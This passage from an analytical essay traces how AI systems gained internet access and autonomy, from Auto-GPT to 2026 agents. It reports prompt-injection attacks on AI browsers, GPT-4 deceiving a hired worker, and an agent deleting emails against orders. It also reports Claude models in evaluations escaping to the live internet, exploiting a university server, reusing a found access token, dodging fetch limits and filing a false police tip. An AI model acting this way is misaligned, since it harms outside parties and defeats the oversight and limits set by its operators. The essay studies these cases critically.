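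OpenAI had less control over what other people built with its models. On 30 March, a week after the plugins announcement, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that anyone could connect to GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid API. The user typed in a goal, and the program had the model break the goal into tasks, search the web, write files and run code. By default it asked for approval before every action. A "continuous mode" removed this step, and Richards warned in the instructions that the mode was potentially dangerous.

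Somebody soon ran Auto-GPT in continuous mode under the name ChaosGPT, with the goal of destroying humanity. It searched for information on powerful weapons and posted about them on Twitter, and nothing came of it. Auto-GPT generally worked poorly, getting stuck in loops and running up bills. But it appeared only sixteen days after GPT-4 went on sale, and one programmer was enough to give the model a kind of access that OpenAI had just explained it was withholding from ChatGPT.

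ChatGPT's browser went offline again on 3 July 2023, when OpenAI disabled it over copyright concerns. OpenAI had found that ChatGPT might supply the full text of a web page if a user asked for it, which could let people read articles without paying for them. The company said it wanted to do right by the owners of the content. It restored browsing almost three months later, on 27 September, after giving websites a way to refuse it.

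### From reading pages to operating computers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released "computer use" as a public test on 22 October 2024. Software sends Claude pictures of a screen, and Claude replies with instructions to move the cursor, click or type. This gave the model access to almost any program a person can operate, without a special connection. At first, it completed only 14.9 per cent of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, while people complete more than 70 per cent.

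Anthropic advised developers to run Claude on a separate virtual machine, keep passwords away from it, limit it to a list of approved sites and have a person confirm anything with real consequences. It also tried to steer the model away from posting on social media and using government websites. Anthropic argued that it was better to start while models were still fairly weak, so that people could find the safety problems before the stakes rose. It thus treated weakness as a reason to hurry, whereas the WebGPT paper had treated it as a reason why access was tolerable for the time being.

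A month later Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools. Connecting ten AI applications to twenty services without a standard takes 200 separate pieces of software. With one, it takes 30, one for each application and each service. The protocol makes access much easier to grant, though it grants none by itself. Its specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse the use of a tool, but leaves application developers to implement this. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, and by the end of that year more than 10,000 public servers offered connections through it.

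OpenAI released Operator in the United States on 23 January 2025 as a product for ordinary customers, though its price of $200 a month put it out of reach for most of them. It worked in a browser on OpenAI's computers, asked the user to take over to enter passwords and payment details, and was supposed to ask before placing an order or sending an email. It refused some tasks, such as bank transfers. Within weeks, Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought him a dozen for $31, including delivery, without asking him first. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

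In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent, which also had a terminal and could connect to a user's email. OpenAI kept the approval steps and launched the agent with ChatGPT's memory turned off, in case a malicious page tried to extract private information from it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, advised people to give the agent only the access it needed and not to use it for anything high-stakes.

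OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent as its first model with "high" capability in biology, meaning that it might help a novice make a dangerous weapon. The company wasn't certain of this and added safeguards as a precaution. Still, it released one of its most widely connected products to the public just as it raised its estimate of the model's dangers. Nakano and colleagues had asked for a heavier burden of proof in this situation. OpenAI published a long safety report, though readers can disagree about whether it met that burden.

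AI browsers let agents use accounts the user is already logged in to, without seeing a password. Perplexity, a search company, released Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Atlas in October. In August 2025, Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet read a login code from the user's email and post it publicly.

That month Anthropic began testing a Claude extension for the Chrome browser with 1,000 customers. In its trials, prompt injection had succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without new defences and 11.2 per cent with them. Anthropic blocked the extension from financial sites and made it ask for permission before publishing or buying anything. When Atlas came out, OpenAI's head of security described prompt injection as an unsolved problem. Both companies released their products with restrictions, knowing they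 had a serious flaw that the companies couldn't fix.

### OpenClaw and personal agents

The programmer Peter Steinberger published the agent now called OpenClaw in late 2025, and it became very popular in January 2026. People install it on their own computer and send it requests through a messaging app such as WhatsApp. It can read and write files, run commands, browse the web, and use any accounts its owner connects. It also runs at intervals to check whether anything needs doing, so it can start work without a request.

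Steinberger acknowledged in the documentation that no setup was perfectly secure. Users could add abilities by downloading "skills" that strangers had written, and security researchers soon found hundreds of malicious ones. In February Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the program had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction. It began deleting emails and continued despite the messages she sent from her phone, until she ran to her computer to stop it. The same month Steinberger joined OpenAI to work on personal agents.

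Large developers sold more restrained versions of the idea. Anthropic's Cowork, released in January 2026, works in folders that the user picks and asks before it deletes anything permanently. But OpenClaw can run on the same companies' models, so their customers could use it instead if they preferred fewer restrictions.

The table places these systems on the six-position scale of access: isolation (1), answering in text (2), reading live pages (3), acting with approval (4), acting without approval (5) and having the final say (6).

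| Date | System | What it could do | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Watson | Answer quiz questions offline | 2 |
| March 2016 | Tay | Post on Twitter | 5 |
| December 2021 | WebGPT | Search and follow links | 3 |
| February 2023 | Bing Chat | Answer from live search results | 3 |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Read pages and use outside services | 3 or 4 |
| March 2023 | Auto-GPT | Search, write files and run code | 4, or 5 in continuous mode |
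| October 2024 | Claude computer use | Operate a computer by its screen | 4 or 5, as the developer chose |
| January 2025 | Operator | Use websites in a remote browser | 4 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Browse, run commands and read email | 4 |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas | Use sites where its owner was logged in | 4 |
| January 2026 | OpenClaw | Use its owner's computer and accounts | 4 or 5, as the owner chose |

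Tay had an unusually high position for 2016, but it could only post. Later systems could do far more at the same position or a lower one. Individual programmers created Auto-GPT and OpenClaw, which let users turn approval off, while the big companies mostly kept approval steps in the products they sold to the public.

### Whether models go online during training

Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It website, write that AIs "aren't given internet access while training", although the computers that train them are online. WebGPT is a clear counterexample. During reinforcement learning, the model itself sent searches to Bing and opened live pages, and OpenAI adjusted its weights according to the results. Its imitation learning used recordings of people browsing instead. The best version of WebGPT didn't use reinforcement learning, but other versions did.

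Their claim does hold for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict saved text. The model takes no actions then, so it has no use for an internet connection. Access matters in the later stages, which teach the model to act.

Developers have differed on whether to give models internet access during training. Anthropic kept Claude offline when it trained the model for computer use in 2024, citing safety. Claude practised on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and the company was surprised at how quickly it learned to use others. Evidently, a model at that level of skill could learn to use the internet without being connected to it during training.

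Other developers trained agents on the live web. In 2025 researchers in Shanghai did this with an agent called DeepResearcher, using reinforcement learning, because they thought a fixed collection of documents was too tidy to prepare it for real searching. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi-Researcher agent with a real-time search tool. OpenAI trained its deep research tool by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, but did not specify in its announcement whether the pages were live or saved copies. Researchers at Alibaba instead replaced the search engine with a language model that made up the search results, mainly because hundreds of thousands of real searches cost too much and the quality of the results was hard to control.

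So Yudkowsky and Soares gave developers too much credit on this point. Developers gave some AI systems live internet access during training, and when they avoided doing so, safety was only sometimes the reason.

### Evaluations in 2026 and the partial reversal

Testers also connected models to the internet. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could gather resources and avoid being shut down. The model had access to the web through a researcher, who carried out its steps. It asked a hired worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and claimed to be a person with poor eyesight.

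By 2026, models no longer needed such help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute has since changed the practice.

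In other tests, the internet connection was a mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August in a set of online runs that the first review had missed. One outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured it.

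After finding the fourth case, Anthropic had to widen its search to about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training, to check that it had missed nothing worse. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, though an address in a transcript doesn't prove that the model was connected. Claude reviewed those transcripts and found no further case as serious as the four. Lampson doubted that anyone could list every channel, and Anthropic at first lacked even a complete list of the runs with an open connection.

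According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by the end of August the company had built a classifier to automatically detect models that probed their test environment or unexpectedly got online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic also paused some training and moved some teams onto security work until they met set conditions.

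Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases on 9 October. The best known began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the site gave no description of a suspect.

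The site's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in October. The police department called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the department as saying that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

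Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. The company thinks Claude was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though it said this view might change. That seems plausible, and if so, the episode required neither a hostile goal nor an escape. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues kept WebGPT from using forms by giving it a browser with no command for them, which is a firmer limit than a list of instructions that someone has to make complete.

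In most of the other cases, Claude worked around an obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, couldn't reach a scientific tool on a university's website. It found a script there that would return any requested file, used the script to read its own code, discovered a flaw, and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database that normally requires a fee. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services, which replace a web address with a shorter one, to get around limits on the pages it could fetch.

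In the university case, Claude started by reading files and ended up controlling part of the server, which shows that the distinction between reading and acting may give a site little protection from a capable model. The WebGPT paper had relied on its model being too weak to do this kind of thing, and by 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption.

Anthropic judged that these cases had done minimal harm and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. But it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It moved some public tests offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed computers with stronger containment. It conceded that training Claude to behave better would not be enough on its own, at least in the short term.

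The suspension applied to Anthropic's evaluations but not to the products its customers use. There is a case for restricting evaluations first, since testers may run models before release and without the usual safeguards. But a model tested offline may behave differently from one on the real web, and the false tip was discovered because a model had encountered a real form. Anthropic will have to detect such behaviour using imitation websites, which are safer but may be easier for a model to recognise as fake.

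### Who was right about isolation

Yudkowsky and Soares recall skeptics who, about fifteen years earlier, insisted that nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Their own answer to whether developers will keep AI in a box is "They won't." The record of AI products supports them. No leading developer kept its main chatbot offline for long for safety reasons. IBM and OpenAI did each keep a system off the web, but IBM did so out of concern for quiz contestants and OpenAI out of concern for publishers.

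This was easier to say by the time they wrote it, because chatbots were already searching the web. They say that fifteen years earlier, their answer was that a fully isolated AI would be useless. That would give developers a strong reason to connect their systems, but it doesn't establish how quickly or how extensively they would do so. Their observation that small developers connect new models to every tool they can find is a better guide to those details, and Auto-GPT and OpenClaw fit it closely.

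The claim that the labs are "making every effort" to put their AIs online goes too far. OpenAI limited ChatGPT's browser to reading in March 2023 and didn't sell an agent that could fill in forms for its users, Operator, until January 2025. Operator asked users for approval, and Anthropic kept its model offline while training it to use computers. The companies gave something up by setting these limits. For most of the limits, though, either the companies loosened them within a couple of years or outsiders got around them much sooner.

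The skeptics expected sensible people to isolate AI systems, and this prediction held up best in tests of dangerous abilities, where Anthropic and OpenAI did try to isolate models. The isolation failed, in Anthropic's four cases because of a wrong setting that nobody noticed for months. Yudkowsky had spent hours in a chat window persuading gatekeepers to release him, but Claude reached the internet without having to persuade anyone.

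A skeptic can object that none of these systems was the superintelligence that the old debate was about, and that people would be more careful with one. Anthropic's suspension is some evidence for this, since a company under heavy competition gave up something useful after seeing its models misbehave. But developers widened access while their models became much more capable, and the suspension came after the incidents and did not cover Anthropic's products. A harder test would be for a developer to remove internet access from a paid product because of what the model might do with it. Removing it is feasible, since OpenAI went without ChatGPT's browser for 86 days in 2023.

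## Why developers connected their systems instead of isolating them

OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's browser for 86 days, which showed that a company can take a connected product offline, but developers seldom wanted to. Connected systems were more useful, the models of the day seemed too weak to do much harm, developers learned things from release that they could not learn from testing, and rivals were going to connect their own systems anyway.

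### Tools that advise and agents that act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a way to benefit from advanced AI without confining it or letting it act. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell didn't plan to recommend Yudkowsky's organisation to donors. One of his complaints was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

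His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Tools and agents both use their data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If a programmer can separate the calculation from the execution, they can build a tool by leaving the execution out.

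Karnofsky distinguished a tool from a boxed Oracle. People imagine the Oracle as wanting something and being held back by force, so they have to worry that it will trick them. He argued that a tool wants nothing, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone, though it might misread a question and rank a bad option first. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could.

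Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that most software acts without asking anyone. A car doesn't suggest a new fuel mix to its driver, and a trading program places its orders within microseconds. People overestimate how much software gives advice because advisory software is the kind they see. Asking for human approval is usually impractical or adds too little. He also thought it would be hard to build a tool that could explain its recommendations. A chess computer's full explanation of why a move is best, for example, is a tree of billions of positions.

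Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that tools would lose to agents on economic and technical grounds. The economic argument is that people want results, and advice is only a substitute. A driver, for example, wants to reach her destination, and directions only help her get there. Waiting for a person also slows a system down, and eventually the person may make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

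Gwern argues that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what to look at learns faster. Suppose a program has to find a boundary between 0 and 1, and can learn which side of it a point lies on. It needs roughly a thousand random points to locate the boundary to within a thousandth. If it chooses each point itself, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only ten. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool on any task.

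The history of language models fits the economic argument better than the technical one. They got much of their general ability from pretraining, in which they take no actions. Training them to act came later and helped a great deal with long tasks. But many of the actions on Gwern's list, such as choosing training examples or deciding how long to think, happen inside the developer's computers. Anthropic taught Claude to operate a computer without giving it internet access. So the technical argument gives developers a good reason to build agents, but a weaker one to connect them to the internet.

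The stronger reason is customer demand, since an assistant without a connection can't book a flight. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the labs are trying to make AIs agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. *Tools want to become agents* points out that even a pure tool, asked for the best plan, will consider all of its owner's resources, including itself, and may recommend that the owner let it act.

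Karnofsky had similarly thought that people could give a tool more freedom to collect data by dropping particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work as intended. The office manager at the furniture importer did much the same with her assistant's emails. In a system built like this, the difference between a tool and an agent is a setting the user can change. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once thought the distinction might be why AI experts weren't worried, and that he had changed his view as he got to know the field.

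### Too weak to be dangerous

OpenAI's researchers accepted the risk of connecting WebGPT largely because GPT-3 was weak, and they were probably right about GPT-3. The same kind of judgment becomes a problem when a developer makes it about every new model.

Suppose each model is 10 per cent more dangerous than the one before. Reviewers compare it with its predecessor, which did no serious harm, and find the difference small. They approve it, and it becomes the standard for the next review. After twenty rounds the danger has grown to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 times its original level, although nobody approved a large increase. If the reviewers had decided at the outset to stop at three times the original level, they would have stopped at the twelfth round. A clean record doesn't help much, because it shows only that the earlier models were safe enough.

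Anthropic did try to set thresholds in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of ability. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the company also committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

The thresholds changed over time. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running. Reaching that threshold would now lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards, which Anthropic no longer thought necessary at that level. The company redefined its threshold for automated AI research in February 2026, then adjusted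 it in April and again in July. None of the four thresholds in the July version marks a point at which a model should be disconnected from the internet.

Some of this had honest reasons. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, it explained that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests in biology, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

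Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because, as Williams and Freund note, crossing one could trigger very costly measures or even a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

Still, the thresholds had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons without being sure that its models needed them. A developer that judged each case afresh would have found it easier to wait. But a threshold constrains a company much less when the company can change it and decides whether a model has reached it.

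### Learning from release

Developers also argue that some problems appear only when people use a system, so systems should be released gradually and corrected along the way. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Anthropic used a version of the argument when it released computer use in 2024.

Anthropic applied the same approach to Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, in June 2026. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, says the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. The model's safeguards would pass some legitimate scientific and security work to a weaker model, and Anthropic expected this to happen less often as testing continued after release.

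The argument has considerable support, since Operator's unrequested purchase of eggs and Claude's false police tip both exposed problems that earlier testing had missed. But learning this way depends on mistakes being small and on somebody noticing them before the next release. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip. In the mixed case, an AI waiting for more power behaves well until people trust it, so its developer would see nothing alarming until it was too late.

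The argument also doesn't require a release to everyone. Anthropic first tried its Chrome extension on 1,000 customers, and it could have learned a lot from them without adding millions more. Commercial reasons better explain the rest of the expansion.

### Two companies and a payoff table

Competition could push companies to connect their systems even if they would all prefer that none of them did. Suppose companies A and B sell similar AI systems in a market worth 10 (the numbers here are invented), and each can isolate its system or connect it. If they make the same choice, they get 5 each. If only one connects, it has the more useful product, so it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each connected system also costs each company an expected 2, for instance through accidents that turn the public against the whole industry.

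| | B isolates | B connects |
|---|---|---|
| **A isolates** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A connects** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B isolates, A gets 7 by connecting and only 5 by isolating. If B connects, A gets 1 by connecting and −1 by isolating. Whatever B does, A does better by connecting, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both connect and get 1 each, when they would have got 5 each if both had isolated.

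The result depends on a company gaining more in sales from connecting its system (4) than it loses from the resulting harm (2). If the harm were 5 per system, each company would do better to isolate its system, whatever its rival did. A fine of 3 for connecting would have the same effect.

It also depends on the market staying about the same size. If connecting both systems brought each company more than 4 in new business, both would be glad to have done it, and usefulness alone would explain their choice. (People outside the two companies might not be glad, but the table leaves out their losses.)

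Repeating the choice every year can also help, because A can stop isolating if B does. If B broke the arrangement, it would gain 2 in the first year and lose 4 in every year after that. This works only if each company cares enough about later years and can detect cheating, and it gets harder as more companies join the market.

The companies might also dislike going first. Suppose each counts being the first to connect as a loss of 3. Connecting while the rival isolates is then worth 4, less than the 5 from isolating too, but connecting after the rival connects still beats isolating. Each company will therefore do what it expects the other to do, so both isolating and both connecting are stable outcomes.

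Anthropic promises in its scaling policy to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risks and Anthropic can't yet match them. Otherwise, it won't commit to all the precautions it recommends for the industry. It argues that if one developer paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

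Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led this rewrite. In 2012 he had attributed the decision to race ahead with an agent to "shortsighted greed", and had recommended security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they notice that Anthropic has changed its starting point. It used to start from strong precautions that it could relax if rivals didn't match them, and now it starts from weaker ones that it strengthens if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters a great deal in a game with two stable outcomes, because companies that all wait for someone else to be careful will end up in the bad one.

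Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risk in general, so it is only indirect evidence about internet access. The market for agents provides more direct evidence. On 21 October 2026, twelve days after reporting that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on real websites, Anthropic launched a proactive agent called Claude Duet. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) carries a news item describing Duet as the company's answer to agents from Meta and OpenAI. That is a journalist's description, not a stated motive, though Anthropic was very probably paying attention to its rivals.

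A company that only wanted the money would also blame its competitors, and in the table it would behave exactly like a reluctant one. One way to tell them apart is whether the company works for rules that would bind everyone, including itself. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less of this than its own reasoning calls for.

### Whether safety advocates helped bring this about

Some people who worry about AI partly blame their own side for this. They say Yudkowsky and others argued so effectively against boxing (isolating an AI system from the outside world) that optimists stopped proposing it, and that safety advocates were then dismayed when companies put their models online. Hardly anyone had campaigned for isolation. When somebody suggested a modest version, such as training a system on data without any people in it and selling the games it designed, the usual objection was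 that this wouldn't contain a vastly superhuman mind. But it might have contained earlier systems and given people time to study them.

The reply to this charge is that no serious developer would have accepted isolation, whatever the advocates said. None of the developers' reasons for connecting their systems depended on believing that confinement fails. Nakano and colleagues knew about the debate over boxing and connected WebGPT to the internet anyway. The charge also exaggerates how united the advocates were, since Yampolskiy had designed a confinement protocol and Shulman still supported boxing after losing his AI-box game.

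The reply seems right about full isolation but less convincing about smaller measures. A company that fully isolated its systems would have lost most of its customers, while smaller measures often required little sacrifice. OpenAI limited ChatGPT's first browser to reading, and Anthropic kept some training offline, both without a public campaign. Norms can also spread between companies. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. A campaign to keep training offline, or to stop agents from filling in forms, might have delayed those steps by a year or two, but nobody tried one, so we can't know.

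### Models that companies held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers didn't know about. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company withheld it largely because attackers could use the same skills. Anthropic instead offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, so that they could start fixing the flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary.

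This counts against the idea that companies will always release whatever they can sell. In the payoff table, the expected harm had risen above the expected sales. The danger was unusually concrete because Anthropic could point to particular flaws in software that nearly everyone uses. The damage would also have come quickly and been easy to trace to its model. Axios reports that OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills for vetted researchers and partners.

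Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview but did not isolate it. The company's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) records that Amazon offered the model to approved customers through its commercial cloud on the day of the announcement. In one of the cases Anthropic reported that October, Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server.

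Anthropic states in a footnote that its scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company decided to do so on its own judgment, as developers had decided what to do with every earlier model, and a company can reverse such a decision just as freely.

The general public waited nine weeks for access, until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the new restricted version. When a user asks for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to a weaker model. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) reports that this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on better safeguards, and by June it believed it had them.

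## What people now let AI systems do without checking

The customers Anthropic selected to use Claude Mythos Preview decided how closely to watch it. Once an agent can use a mailbox or change a company's code, the people responsible for it can approve every action, approve only some, or stop checking what it does.

People can delegate a task without delegating authority. If a programmer has an agent write code and reads it before adding it to her product, she has delegated only the task, because the product doesn't change until she agrees. If the agent can add the code itself, she has delegated authority too. A company can delegate nearly all of its programming and keep all of the authority, so the share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much power people have given it.

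### The cost of waiting

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, at first asked permission by default before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as safe but notes that a user can't start a large task and walk away, because the agent will keep stopping to ask.

A formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the price of such stops. Suppose a job takes one hour when people do all of it. Now people keep a share h of the work, and an AI does the rest s times faster. The job takes h + (1 − h)/s hours, so the whole speeds up by

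1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

If the AI is 100 times faster than a person and people keep 10 per cent of a one-hour job, the job takes 0.109 hours, about 9 times faster than before. If they keep 1 per cent, it takes 0.0199 hours, about 50 times faster. The firm would gain much more by removing people than by buying a better AI, because while people do a tenth of the work, even an infinitely fast AI can't make the job more than 10 times faster.

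The temptation to reduce human checking grows with the speed of the AI. If the AI were only twice as fast as a person, cutting the human share of the work from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the overall speedup from 1.8 times to 2, and most managers wouldn't bother.

The formula assumes that the AI's work needs no extra checking. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tested something close to this using records of 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. They estimated the effects of AI coding tools from differences in when firms adopted them. Agents made programmers more productive, but reviewing became the bottleneck, so part of the gain never reached the firms' output. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. In the example above, if the extra reviewing took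 another tenth of an hour, the gain would fall from about 9 times to less than 5.

Anthropic has the same bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They increasingly used Claude to keep track of their Claude agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that the share of employees' sessions spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent.

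Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the researchers never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, and the person it is waiting for may have something better to do. Still, an employee who feels surrounded by agents asking for attention can easily get some peace by letting them proceed without asking.

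### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfectly attentive user would approve just as many if 97 per cent of the commands were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

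Anthropic suspected that many people were approving permission prompts by reflex, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. By June 2026, about half of the people running Claude Code in a terminal had written rules approving some commands in advance, and many of the rules were so broad that almost any command would pass. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Both figures measure delegated authority, since the commands run without anyone approving each one.

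Anthropic then tested whether people would notice a bad command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

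The company gave the same 1,053 commands to "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The classifier blocked 937. Testers clicking through prompts refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers get more out of an agent that runs for hours. It also compared its classifier with tired people doing a tedious job, which is a low standard. A reviewer who saw three commands a day and had time to think might do far better. Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but he notes that the classifier still missed 11 per cent. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

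On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This change moved the default from position 4 on the scale of access, acting with approval, to position 5, acting without it. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar setting called Auto-review.

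Authority over individual commands passed from the user to a second AI system. The user can still change the setting, and a company's administrators can switch auto mode off for everyone. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But Anthropic chose the default, and it applies to everyone who never opens the settings.

### Automation bias

Psychologists named this kind of lapse "automation bias" long before language models existed. It is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to act on the machine's bad advice.

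AI advice can sway experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their answer to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38.

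The researchers put the rate of automation bias at 7 per cent (38 of 560 cases). That understates how readily experts followed bad advice, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right and cases in which the expert was already wrong. The expert could not have abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in either kind of case. Time pressure left the rate about the same but made the errors larger.

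Other studies have found weaker effects or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine gave tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend to online workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that didn't find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own jobs.

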